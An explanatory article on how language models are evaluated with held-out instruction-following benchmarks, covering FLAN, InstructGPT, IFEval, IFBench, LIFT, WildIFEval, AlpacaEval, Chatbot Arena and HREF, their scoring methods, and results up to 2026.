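# Evaluating language models with held-out instruction-following benchmarks

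## What a held-out instruction-following test is

A held-out instruction-following test is a set of requests that did not appear in a language model's training, together with a method for scoring how well the model's answers do what the user asked. Developers use these tests to compare models and to check whether a change in training helped, and most of them publish scores when they release a model. A typical request combines a task with explicit limits on the answer, called constraints, as in "Summarise this article on the phases of the Moon in three sentences for a ten-year-old." A short program can check the number of sentences, but deciding whether the summary suits a ten-year-old takes judgment. How strongly a high score suggests that a model does what people want and leaves them satisfied depends on what the developers held out and what the scoring measured.

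Developers make an assistant in two stages. In the first, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model continues a prompt and often fails to answer it. When given a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, OpenAI's base model GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Evaluators who tested base models therefore put three to eight or more worked examples into each prompt, so that the model had a pattern to continue (Lambert, *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*).

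Post-training turns the base model into one that answers directly. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete recipe. The model first learns to imitate good answers to a large collection of requests, then trains on pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. Finally, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards the model whenever a program confirms that its output is correct.

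A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring them. The usual method, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' description of *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, is to split the data into a training set and a test set, allow anything on the training set, and rank models on the test set. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language model benchmarks, distinguishes the phenomenon of interest (here, instruction following) from the task used as a proxy for it and the metric used to score the answers. The test items are a sample from a much larger set of possible items, and the aim is to learn how well a model would do on that larger set. If test items have leaked into the training data (contamination), a model can score well by recalling them, and its score is then little evidence of how it handles requests outside the sample.

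### What can be held out

Developers hold something out when they neither train a model on it nor use it to make choices while building the model. What they hold out varies a good deal, and the Moon request can illustrate each case.

The least demanding choice is to hold out individual items. The model may have trained on thousands of three-sentence summaries for children, but not on the one in the test. Success shows that the model did not simply memorise the answer, but it does not show whether the model could follow an unfamiliar kind of constraint.

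Holding out constraint types addresses that. For example, a model trained on word limits and required keywords, but never on sentence counts, can be tested on a sentence count. IFBench, the benchmark introduced in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), holds out both prompts and constraint types. It combines previously unreleased user prompts with 58 kinds of constraint that are absent from the older test IFEval.

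Developers can go further and hold out whole tasks. For example, they could remove every summarisation exercise from post-training, whatever its topic or length, and then ask the model to summarise a text.

Another option is to hold out users. All requests from the teacher who typed the Moon request would then stay out of the training data. This matters because people repeat themselves. A teacher may paste a new article into the same wording every week, and a random split of the requests would put near copies in both the training data and the test.

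Finally, developers can hold out the test itself by not looking at its scores until the model is finished. They use benchmark results to choose between data mixtures, settings and saved versions of a model, so a model can become tuned to a test even if none of the test's items enter training. Lambert and colleagues divided their evaluations into a development suite, which guided their decisions, and an unseen suite, whose scores they did not examine while developing their models. They used the gap between the two to estimate how far their choices had overfitted, that is, improved results on particular tests more than the abilities those tests are meant to measure.

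A test is held out only relative to a particular model. Lambert and colleagues could vouch that a test was held out for their own models, but they could not rule out that closed models had been trained on it. According to Lambert, no laboratory discloses which public benchmarks it held out and which it used to guide development.

### Two early designs

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) used a strict design for holding out whole tasks. They wanted to test whether a model trained on many tasks phrased as instructions could then do a kind of task it had not been trained on. They started with a pretrained model with 137 billion parameters and sorted 62 existing research datasets into twelve clusters by type of task. For each dataset they wrote ten instruction templates by hand. A few of these reversed the task, so that a dataset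 of film reviews labelled by sentiment could also yield requests to write a review. They called the trained model FLAN.

For each cluster they wanted to test, Wei and colleagues trained a separate version of the model on the other clusters. They defined an unseen task more strictly than some earlier researchers, who had counted a dataset as unseen if that same dataset was missing from training. Under the looser definition, a model could be trained on one dataset of a given kind and tested on another. Before testing on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, Wei and colleagues removed all the inference datasets from training. They also removed the paraphrase datasets, because judging whether two sentences mean the same thing is so similar to judging whether one implies the other.

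With no worked examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, using the template that had done best on each dataset's development data. Scores on the held-out clusters mostly rose as the number of training clusters grew. But in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, the same training lowered performance on held-out tasks, so practice on some instructions does not always help with others. The held-out clusters were excluded only from instruction training. The pretraining data included web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, so the model may well have seen text resembling any of these tasks.

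OpenAI's 2022 test design held out people. Ouyang and colleagues post-trained GPT-3 on requests that customers had typed into the company's web interface, along with some that about 40 hired contractors had written. The contractors also wrote example answers and ranked alternative answers from the models. A second model was trained to predict those rankings, and its predictions served as the reward in the further training that produced InstructGPT.

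The researchers split the customers' requests by user ID so that no customer appeared in both the training and held-out data. They also capped each customer at 200 requests and removed requests that shared a long opening. Contractors then compared the models' answers to the held-out customers' requests. The largest InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3, meaning the share of comparisons in which contractors preferred its answer, was 85%, give or take 3 points. To check whether the model had merely learned the tastes of the people who trained it, the researchers also used a second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

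The researchers did not hold out tasks, so one customer's test request for a story could closely resemble another customer's training request.

Ouyang and colleagues did compare the two designs directly in one experiment. They trained GPT-3 on FLAN's data and tested it on their customers' requests, where contractors preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time. InstructGPT had an advantage, since its training requests came from the same source as the test, but their explanation for the result is still plausible. Research datasets tend to contain tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering, which made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model can therefore do well on unfamiliar tasks from one source and still handle requests from another rather badly.

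### Two senses of alignment

People often cite instruction-following scores as evidence of alignment, a word with a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow sense, an aligned model does what its user intends. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes this from merely following the instruction. The standard example is King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold was granted literally. Similarly, an assistant that answered the Moon request with three sentences of eighty words each would follow the instruction but be no use to a child.

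The wide sense adds honesty and the avoidance of harm. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) define an aligned AI as helpful, honest and harmless. They say helpfulness includes asking for missing details and sometimes redirecting an ill-informed request. Honesty includes calibration, so claims that a model makes with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. They acknowledge that the three can conflict. For example, an assistant that helps a user build a bomb does what the user intends but endangers other people.

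The InstructGPT paper uses both senses. Ouyang and colleagues set out to train models that act in accordance with the user's intentions, both explicit, such as an instruction, and implicit, such as staying truthful and avoiding harm. They evaluate the models with a framework close to "helpful, honest and harmless". According to *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), researchers still rarely address the difference between values and preferences explicitly, and they often name desires and intentions as goals of alignment too.

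A test made of checkable constraints covers only the explicit part of the narrow sense. Human raters can assess some of the implicit part, but only indirectly. The InstructGPT contractors had not written the customers' requests, so they had to guess what each customer meant. They were also told to skip requests where the task was very unclear, which may be exactly the cases where working out an intention is hard.

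Honesty and harm needed separate measurements. On tasks such as summarisation, where the answer should contain only information from the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. To measure harm, the researchers first had contractors judge whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people would use the text, so they switched to narrower signs, such as sexual or violent content. A model that follows instructions better can also produce more harmful text. When the prompt explicitly asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's, which would count as an improvement on a test of compliance alone.

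*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's current statement of what it wants from its models, also distinguishes helping from obeying. It excludes "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user" from what it means by helpfulness. A model should weigh a person's immediate wishes along with their final goals, unstated standards, autonomy and wellbeing. In one example, a user asks for "a word that means happy" but would probably like several. A program that checks for exactly one word would reject the better answer.

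### Compliance, quality, preference and satisfaction

Even for a single user with a harmless request, "the model did what I wanted" can mean several things. Suppose one assistant answers the Moon request in three short, friendly sentences, but wrongly says that the Moon changes shape because the Earth's shadow falls across it. A second assistant correctly explains that people on Earth see more or less of the Moon's sunlit half as it orbits the Earth, but uses four sentences.

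Compliance is meeting the stated constraints. On the sentence count, the answer about the shadow passes and the correct answer fails.

Quality is how well the answer does its job. The ranking reverses on quality, because a clear explanation that runs one sentence over the limit helps a child more than a wrong one that stays within it. Some constraints conflict directly with quality. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A model can write a usable recipe or follow the rule, but it will struggle to do both.

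A preference is a choice between two answers, so a person can prefer the better of two bad summaries. It also depends on who is choosing. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another in about 73% of comparisons. A rater who knows no astronomy might well pick the answer about the shadow because it is shorter and keeps to the limit.

Ouyang and colleagues had contractors separately mark whether an answer satisfied the constraint in the instruction, rate its overall quality from 1 to 7, and say which answers they preferred. InstructGPT followed explicit constraints better than GPT-3, though the researchers note that it could still fail at requests such as writing a summary in a set number of sentences.

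Contractors comparing two texts on a screen could not record how satisfied a user would be after using the answer, because they judged it before anyone had used it. A teacher may prefer the shorter summary, read it to the class the next day, and learn from a pupil that it is wrong.

Researchers can survey users about their satisfaction, but those who have only the transcripts must infer it from behaviour. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) combines a language model's five-point rating of each conversation with clues in the user's next message. Thanks count in favour of the previous answer, while corrections and words such as "no" or "don't" count against it. A user who gives up and closes the window leaves no next message. Choices are also an uncertain guide, because a person may click on a link without benefiting from it, as *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024)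 points out. Ouyang and colleagues saw a related problem in their data, because many of their customers were building products for other people. Such a customer may want a model that keeps people on the platform for as long as possible, which is not necessarily what those people want.

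## Tests that a program can score

Compliance is the easiest of these to measure, because a short program can replace a human judge for some constraints. In *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, which became the most popular test of this kind. They thought that human ratings were slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that a language model's ratings were only as reliable as the model. They therefore used only constraints that a program can check, such as a word count, and left out ones such as a funny tone.

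### How IFEval works

IFEval starts from 25 constraint templates, most with blanks to fill in. One template requires at least, around or at most N words, and becomes a constraint once N is replaced with a number. Other templates set the number of sentences or paragraphs, require or forbid particular words, specify the answer's language, ban commas, or require all capital letters. Several concern layout, such as a title in double angle brackets or an exact number of bullet points. Zhou and colleagues chose constraints they thought were either easy to check or common in real use.

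Each template has its own checking function, which takes an answer and returns true or false. For the comma ban, the function only has to search for a comma. Counting sentences needs more care, since the full stop in "Dr." does not end a sentence.

To write the prompts, Zhou and colleagues attached one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple task, such as writing an essay. Random choice produces some absurd combinations, such as five paragraphs in fewer than 20 words, so they used a language model to find and remove these. They then used a model to reword the remaining prompts, so that no model could do well on the test just by recognising one phrasing. Finally, they checked and edited every prompt by hand, which left 541.

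One of these prompts asks who built the first artificial ice rink. It requests a name, a location and a year, and sets a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the word limit, so the answer "John Gamgee, London, 1876" passes, but an equally short answer with the wrong name would also pass.

### Four ways to count a pass

Even a simple check can reject an answer that most people would accept. Suppose a prompt says to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts those words in bold. Many models mark bold text with asterisks, so the email ends with two asterisks instead of the word "cake", and the program returns false.

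Zhou and colleagues report two scores. Strict accuracy applies the checking function to the answer exactly as the model wrote it. Loose accuracy also applies it to copies edited by removing the asterisks, deleting the first line (often something like "Sure, here it is"), deleting the last line, or any combination of these. This gives eight versions, including the original, and the answer passes if any version does. Loose accuracy can be too generous, since an answer that exceeds its word limit will pass if deleting the first line makes it short enough. The researchers therefore treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one.

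There are two ways to add up the results. Constraint-level accuracy is the share of all constraints that the model met, and prompt-level accuracy is the share of prompts in which it met every constraint. Prompt-level accuracy is usually lower, because a prompt counts as failed if the model misses even one constraint. If a model meets each of two constraints 80% of the time, and the two are independent, it meets both in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of prompts. With three such constraints, it meets all of them in about 51%.

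Zhou and colleagues published all four figures for two models of 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 and a small version of Google's PaLM 2:

| Measure | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 S |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level, strict | 76.9% | 43.1% |
| Prompt-level, loose | 79.3% | 47.0% |
| Constraint-level, strict | 83.6% | 55.8% |
| Constraint-level, loose | 85.4% | 59.1% |

The gap between instruction-level and prompt-level accuracy is about what independent failures would produce. According to *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), 56.4% of IFEval's prompts have one constraint, 33.1% have two and 10.5% have three. A model that meets each constraint independently with probability *p* should therefore pass a share of prompts equal to 0.564*p* + 0.331*p*² + 0.105*p*³. GPT-4 met 83.6% of constraints under strict scoring, for which the formula gives a prompt pass rate of 76.4%. Its actual rate was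 76.9%. For PaLM 2, the formula gives 43.6%, and the actual rate was 43.1%. So these models do not seem to have tended to fail all of a prompt's constraints together.

Published scores are not always comparable, because researchers choose different measures. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data* (2026) averages all four, which would give GPT-4 a score of 81.3%. The same answers could score from 76.9% to 85.4%, depending on the measure.

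A single score can also hide large changes in which constraints a model meets. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran five of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on IFEval with and without a setting that makes them write out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning lowered the prompt-level score by 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10% to 20% of prompts switched between pass and fail. The models got better at constraints that require planning the whole answer, such as coordinating its parts, and worse at constraints that a single stray word or punctuation mark can break.

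Senthil Kumar sorted the constraints into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the pattern in those models partly reflects the sorting. Applying the same groups to four models from another family, Tencent's Hunyuan, gives better evidence. With reasoning on, these models gained 11 to 20 points on planning constraints and lost 5 to 10 on exact ones. Longer answers explain much of the loss, at least in Qwen3. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar lengths, the loss on exact constraints shrank from 8.5 points to about 2.

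### New constraints: IFEval-OOD and IFBench

By 2025, some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, according to Pyatkin and colleagues. These scores were hard to interpret because anyone can generate unlimited practice material by filling in the benchmark's 25 public templates with new values. Nvidia's technical report on its Nemotron-4 340B model, for example, describes making training data by combining instructions with IFEval's constraints. A model trained this way might have learned to follow constraints in general or only the 25 kinds in the benchmark.

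Lambert and colleagues made a first attempt to tell these apart while developing the Tülu 3 models. Their test, IFEval-OOD (for "out of distribution"), has 52 constraints in six categories. They collected some from a group of researchers and wrote the rest themselves. For five of the categories, they combined each constraint with ten requests that were not in their training data, taken from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. People then checked that the request and the constraint made sense together. For instance, a request to paraphrase one sentence that contains no names does not fit with a requirement to mention at least 23 people. If fewer than five good prompts remained for a constraint, the researchers paired it with more requests by hand. The sixth category consists of complete prompts that they wrote themselves, such as one for a table of product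 data with a special character in one field.

IFBench followed in mid-2025, from a team that included several of the same people. Pyatkin and colleagues asked users of language models what kinds of constraint they had tried, wrote others to cover basic skills such as counting and copying, and kept those that a Python function could check. This produced 58 constraints in seven categories:

| Category | Example |
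|---|---|
| Count | Mention at least a given number of different people |
| Ratio | Write two statements for every question |
| Words | Start each word with the next letter of the alphabet |
| Sentence | Make each sentence a fixed number of words longer than the last |
| Format | End every sentence with an emoji |
| Copy | Repeat the request, but change its first word |
| Custom | List the countries of Africa in reverse alphabetical order, one per line |

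The custom items are complete, hand-written prompts. For the other categories, the researchers added one or two constraints to requests that WildChat's creators had withheld from its public release. Again, people checked every combination, and they also looked for cases where a model could fulfill the request or meet the constraint but not both. The final benchmark has 300 prompts and, like IFEval, has strict and loose scores.

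A second version of the test introduces the constraint later in the conversation. The transcript already contains a user's request and an answer, and the model under test only has to rewrite that answer to meet a constraint in the user's next message. This resembles someone reading a draft and deciding that it should be shorter.

The constraints in IFBench vary in how new they are. Most of the 58 look unlike anything in IFEval. One template requires the model to choose from a list of options without explaining its choice, and IFEval already had the same template without the ban on explanations. All six of the examples that Lambert and colleagues gave from IFEval-OOD in 2024 also reappear in IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues released another 29 constraints for training, which they describe as separate from the test. But the two lists share at least one constraint, which requires a certain keyword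 at a certain position in a certain sentence, so a developer who trains on the companion set has not held out every type.

### Constraints on part of an answer

In IFEval and IFBench, each constraint applies to the whole answer, and the score doesn't measure how well the model does the task itself. Training on such scores can encourage a model to neglect the task. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a benchmark of 784 tasks in which the model drafts a document, usually from an outline. Most constraints apply to only one section, and many concern what that section must contain.

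In one LIFT task, a model must write a document about the Ice Hockey World Championships. The history section must explain how the tournament began and why it matters to the sport, use the word "tournament" at least three times, and be in German. A program can count the uses of "tournament" and check the language, but a model judge must decide whether the section covers the history. The judge's verdicts matched human annotations only moderately well, with an F1 score of 0.73 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect). Following the outline accounts for 10% of a task's score, and the other constraints account for 90%. Because models can earn partial credit, a LIFT score is not directly comparable with the share of IFBench prompts that a model passes.

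The best models did very well on the outlined documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96, while the much smaller GPT-5 nano averaged 0.59. Goldstein and colleagues also included tasks without an outline, in which every constraint applies to the entire text, as in IFBench. On these, the two models tied at 0.71, and no model scored above 0.85 on any set, even though the tasks had far fewer constraints. A benchmark that uses only whole-answer constraints could therefore show no difference between two models that differ greatly on longer, structured work.

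Some of the low scores may come from tasks whose constraints contradict each other. Goldstein and colleagues generated the constraints automatically and acknowledge that their procedure does not check all of a task's constraints against one another. Contradictions are presumably more likely when every constraint applies to the same text.

### IFBench scores since 2025

When Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench, most leading models scored below 50%, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, though OpenAI's o3 did better. Scores then rose quickly. In May 2026, Ai2, the research institute where much of the IFBench team works, published results from Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks new models (Ai2, 2026). xAI's Grok 4.20 led with 82.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 77.1% and GPT-5.5 at 75.9%.

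Top scores on IFBench seem to have stopped rising. On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* in late November 2026, Grok 4.3 was first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. All three models were out by June. Artificial Analysis runs each of 294 prompts five times, so the 0.4-point lead equals about one prompt, which is well within the margin of error.

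Artificial Analysis had added IFBench in 2025 to its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into an overall score. In the May post, Ai2 presented the benchmark as not yet saturated, meaning that scores had not bunched near the top. Five weeks later, on 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed it from the index "due to saturation", saying it no longer separated the leading models well enough. IFBench has not returned to the index, and the Artificial Analysis methodology page of late November lists it as an extra test, reported separately from the nine evaluations in the current index.

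The reason for the removal only partly fits the May figures. The leading models from xAI, Google and OpenAI scored within about nine points of one another, which does look like bunching, but the leading Claude models scored far below them.

### Why the Claude models scored low

In the May IFBench results, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 all scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, roughly 20 points behind competing models from OpenAI and Google. Opus 4.7 still ranked near the top of the Intelligence Index, which included IFBench at the time, with 57 points to GPT-5.5's 60.

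Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis gave Ai2 two reasons why progress on IFBench had been slow and uneven. Laboratories put a lot of post-training effort into coding and tool use, and he thinks gains in those areas rarely carry over to following complex instructions. He also said the benchmark's breadth makes it hard to raise the score with a narrow training recipe.

Training priorities could explain why Claude in particular trails, whereas breadth cannot, because every developer's models face the same prompts. Jackson notes that scores cluster by model family, and Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, was within about four points of Opus 4.7, which would be odd if the score depended mainly on general ability. Developers also seem able to reach a score in this range with fairly modest resources, since Pyatkin and colleagues got a model with 7 billion parameters to 53.7% in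 2025 by training it on checkable constraints. This evidence is circumstantial. Jackson's account explains the gap only if Anthropic trained its models less on such constraints than its competitors did, and Ai2's post contains no evidence about that.

Results on LIFT also give some reason to doubt that Claude models are bad at whole-answer constraints in general. On its tasks without an outline, Goldstein and colleagues found no real difference between Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 0.72, and GPT-5.5, which scored 0.71. Opus 4.8 is newer than the Claude model in the May results, so it may have improved. But LIFT's constraints are also more ordinary than IFBench's, with no palindromes or rules about the first letter of each word, so the gap may be specific to unusual constraints.

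The reasoning setting could also affect the scores. Ai2 states it for several of the other models but not for the Claude models. Senthil Kumar showed that turning reasoning on helps with some constraints and hurts with others, so scores could change a good deal on a benchmark that mostly tests one kind. Those experiments did not include Claude, and their overall scores changed by less than four points, far too little to explain a 20-point gap.

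Claude models may sometimes ignore a strange constraint because meeting it would spoil the answer. Anthropic's constitution tells them not to follow instructions naively. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate how well IFBench answers from four models did the underlying task, regardless of the constraint. Tülu 3 70B showed the most positive relationship between meeting constraints and doing the task well, and Qwen2.5-72B the most negative, which suggests that Qwen tended to put the constraint first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell between them, but this is weak evidence about an old model. Rating current models' failed answers in the same way would be a better test. If Claude's failures were unusually good answers to the underlying requests, a low IFBench score would be a poor measure of how useful the model is.

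### Do people write constraints like these?

A user is unlikely to ask for a summary in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. Pyatkin and colleagues used only constraints that a program can check, so they concede that these "might sometimes seem unnatural or contrived". Jackson, however, told Ai2 that IFBench feels closer to real use than earlier tests, citing its casual language, varied tone and length, and focus on common tasks such as summarising and answering factual questions.

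The two views can be reconciled because Jackson is describing the requests, most of which came from real conversations, while Pyatkin and colleagues are describing the constraints they added to those requests. A typical IFBench prompt therefore combines a natural request with an artificial constraint, and the program scores only whether the response meets the constraint.

The WildIFEval benchmark, from Lior, Yehudai and colleagues (*WILDIFEVAL*, 2025), is the best source on the requests people actually write. They started with the first message from each of a million conversations on Chatbot Arena, a website where people try out models. After removing messages that were toxic, about code or not in English, they used a language model to find requests with constraints and kept the 10% identified with the most certainty. Another model then split each request into separate constraints. This produced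 7,523 requests with an average of 3.25 constraints each. The certainty filter probably overrepresents requests with obvious constraints, so the sample is a better guide to what constraints people write than to how often they write them.

The most common types of constraint from real users concern what content to include, avoid or emphasise. Users also specify length, format, tone and quality, request edits to an existing text, and ask the model to adopt a persona. Some of their constraints are as peculiar as anything in IFBench. One user wanted strict iambic pentameter, and another wanted a character who excelled at "ninjutsu, tactics, and battle strategies". Even these usually serve some purpose of the user's, whereas a rule that every word must have a prime number of letters probably doesn't.

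Lior and colleagues used a language model to judge whether answers from 14 models met each constraint. The models failed length constraints most often, especially when users asked for an exact number of words, followed by format constraints. This counts in favour of IFEval, because its templates include these constraints, even though they cover only a small part of what people ask for.

In WildIFEval, models were less likely to meet every constraint in a request as the number of constraints grew, although their chance of meeting any one constraint did not fall. The best models met every constraint in only about 70% of requests. IFBench prompts have at most two constraints, so IFBench scores somewhat overstate how often a model would meet every constraint in a request with four or five. The newer *ComplexIF* (2026) is meant to address this with several constraints, given over several turns,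 that cover both format and meaning. It includes only tasks that a strong model had solved, which guards against impossible combinations.

Lior and colleagues found that WildIFEval and IFEval rank models in a similar order, with a Kendall's tau above 0.82. A tau of 0.82 means that the two benchmarks put about 91% of all possible pairs of models in the same order. This seems to suggest that if IFEval's artificial constraints produce the same ranking as WildIFEval's real ones, developers might as well use the artificial ones, which are cheaper to score.

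The correlation is weaker support than it appears. WildIFEval's ranking agreed about equally well with those of MMLU and GPQA, which are multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning and don't test constraints. The 14 models ranged from 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and large models beat small ones on almost any test. A user is more likely to be choosing between models of similar strength, whose order can change with the type of constraint. Even in this varied group, the ranking on persona constraints agreed poorly with the rankings on most other types. A developer who wants to know whether a model can hold a persona or emphasise the right point will learn little from a program's checks, such as counting commas, and will need a judge that can read the answer.

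## Tests scored by people, model judges and rubrics

A program cannot check whether a summary suits a ten-year-old, so a person or a language model has to judge the answers to such requests. Evaluators can choose the better of two answers, score a single answer against a rubric (a written list of criteria), or compare an answer with one written by a person. They often combine these methods, and they usually use a language model as the judge because it is much cheaper than paying people.

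### Comparing two answers

AlpacaEval is the standard example of comparison by a model judge. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The test has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what people typed into the public demo of an early assistant called Alpaca. The model under test and a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each instruction. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, reads the two answers in random order and gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate, so a model exactly as good as the baseline scores 50%.

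A model judge's biases, such as favouring long answers, affect the result. Dubois and colleagues introduced a statistical correction for answer length. With it, AlpacaEval ranked 38 models in nearly the same order as Chatbot Arena, where people judge the answers. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.98 (1 means an identical order).

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe a site where visitors can type any request and two anonymous models answer side by side. Visitors can continue the conversation before voting. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site shows the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations cannot influence it. By January 2024, about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes. The total had passed 3 million by the time of *The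 Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a critique of the site that partly covers how developers choose which versions of a model to submit.

To turn the votes into a ranking, Chiang and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each model a rating and predicts the outcome of a comparison from the difference between two ratings. If model A has rating *a* and model B has rating *b*, then

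P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

The site publishes its ratings on the chess rating scale, which replaces e^(*b* − *a*) with 10^((*b* − *a*)/400). LMSYS, the research organisation that then ran the site, rated GPT-4 Turbo at 1217 and an older version of GPT-4 at 1153 in its update *Chatbot Arena* (2023). The difference is 64 points, so the formula predicts that GPT-4 Turbo would win 1 / (1 + 10^(−64/400)) = 59% of comparisons between the two.

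LMSYS calculates the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable, counting each tie as half a win and half a loss. Two models' ratings can therefore be compared even if the models were never matched against each other, as long as they have faced some of the same opponents. LMSYS previously used the chess rating method, which updates ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. That makes sense for a chess player who is improving, but most of the models on the site do not change.

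The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 100 points to every model's rating would not change the predictions. This limits what the ratings can show about human satisfaction, which Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called "the ultimate end-to-end metric" in conference slides also titled *Chatbot Arena*. A model could lead the ranking even if most visitors disliked its answers, provided they disliked its rivals' answers more. Visitors can press "both are bad", but the formula predicts only which model wins.

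### HREF: a scoring method for each kind of task

Visitors to Chatbot Arena can ask anything, so a few popular kinds of request dominate the votes. For *HREF*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) chose the kinds of task first. They took eight categories, including brainstorming, summarising and rewriting, from those Ouyang and colleagues had used for requests from OpenAI's customers, and added three for understanding scientific text. They then hired people to write instructions in each category, with a good answer to each. The test has 4,258 instructions.

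Lyu and colleagues keep all 4,258 instructions private and publish only the scores, on a leaderboard. They run open models on their own machines as the baseline and the judge, so the instructions never pass through another company's interface. For developers to check their progress, they released a separate set of 430 instructions, on which models rank in almost the same order as on the private test. The public set covers only eight of the eleven categories, so a model tuned on it is still tested on new instructions in those eight and on three categories that the public set lacks.

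The score is a win rate against Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. Lyu and colleagues considered three main ways of choosing the winner:

- A smaller Llama model with 70 billion parameters reads the instruction and both answers, and picks one.
- The same judge also sees the human-written answer and can use it as a guide.
- Another model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the answer whose embedding is closest to that of the human-written answer wins.

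They ran an agreement study to decide which method to use for each category. For each of 438 instructions, they paired each of four models' answers with the baseline's, which made 1,752 pairs. They chose equal numbers of answers longer and shorter than the baseline's, so that a judge could not do well just by favouring length. Four annotators compared the answers in each pair, drawn from a group of 16 native English speakers with university degrees who had passed a screening test. The annotators did not see the human-written answers and spent about three minutes on each pair.

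To measure agreement, Lyu and colleagues set aside one annotator at a time and checked how often a method's choice matched the most common choice of the other three. They measured agreement among people in the same way, by comparing the annotator they had set aside with the other three. For each category, they kept the method that agreed with people most often:

| Category | Method chosen | Agreement between method and people | Agreement among people |
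|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | Judge alone | 65.3% | 62.6% |
| Summarising | Judge alone | 68.0% | 63.4% |
| Open questions | Embedding | 60.5% | 59.5% |
| Fact checking | Embedding | 71.5% | 71.0% |
| Questions about a supplied text | Judge with human answer | 73.0% | 71.9% |
| Extracting information | Judge with human answer | 75.6% | 73.8% |
| Writing | Judge with human answer | 70.3% | 66.3% |
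| Rewriting | Judge with human answer | 75.4% | 69.9% |
| Classification | Judge with human answer | 68.1% | 69.8% |
| Combining several documents | Judge with human answer | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| Reasoning about numbers | Judge with human answer | 73.8% | 74.3% |
| All | | 69.4% | 67.0% |

The overall agreement figure of 69.4% is probably a little too high, because Lyu and colleagues used the same pairs to choose the best method for each category and to measure agreement. When the judge was given the human-written answer in every category, agreement was 67.9%. Choosing at random gave 48.2%.

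Lyu and colleagues found that most model judges agreed with people more often when they could refer to the human-written answer, even though the judges strongly preferred a model's answer when asked to compare the two directly. They suspect that judges favor the style of model-written text, and that a human-written answer leads them to consider other things, such as whether the content is correct.

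### How a judge can agree with people more than they agree with each other

A method can match people's choices more often than people match one another's, simply by being consistent. Suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that four of them vote independently. The majority of any three will favour A 78% of the time. A judge that always picks A therefore matches the majority 78% of the time, while the fourth person, who picks B 30% of the time, matches it only 61% of the time. The judge's choice is still wrong for the 30% of people who prefer B.

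So the 67% is a useful reference point, but a judge's score can exceed it. The limit that matters to users in this example is 70%, because no judge that gives everyone the same verdict can satisfy more of them than that.

How serious this is depends on the request. If annotators disagree about which answer extracts the right facts from a text, at least one of them has probably made a mistake, and asking more people should help. Disagreement about a list of ideas for a birthday party may only reflect different tastes. Annotators agreed least on open questions, brainstorming, combining documents and summarising, where Lyu and colleagues think people weigh content, detail and tone differently. A higher win rate in these categories suggests that a model has moved closer to the average annotator's taste, which may take it further from a particular user's.

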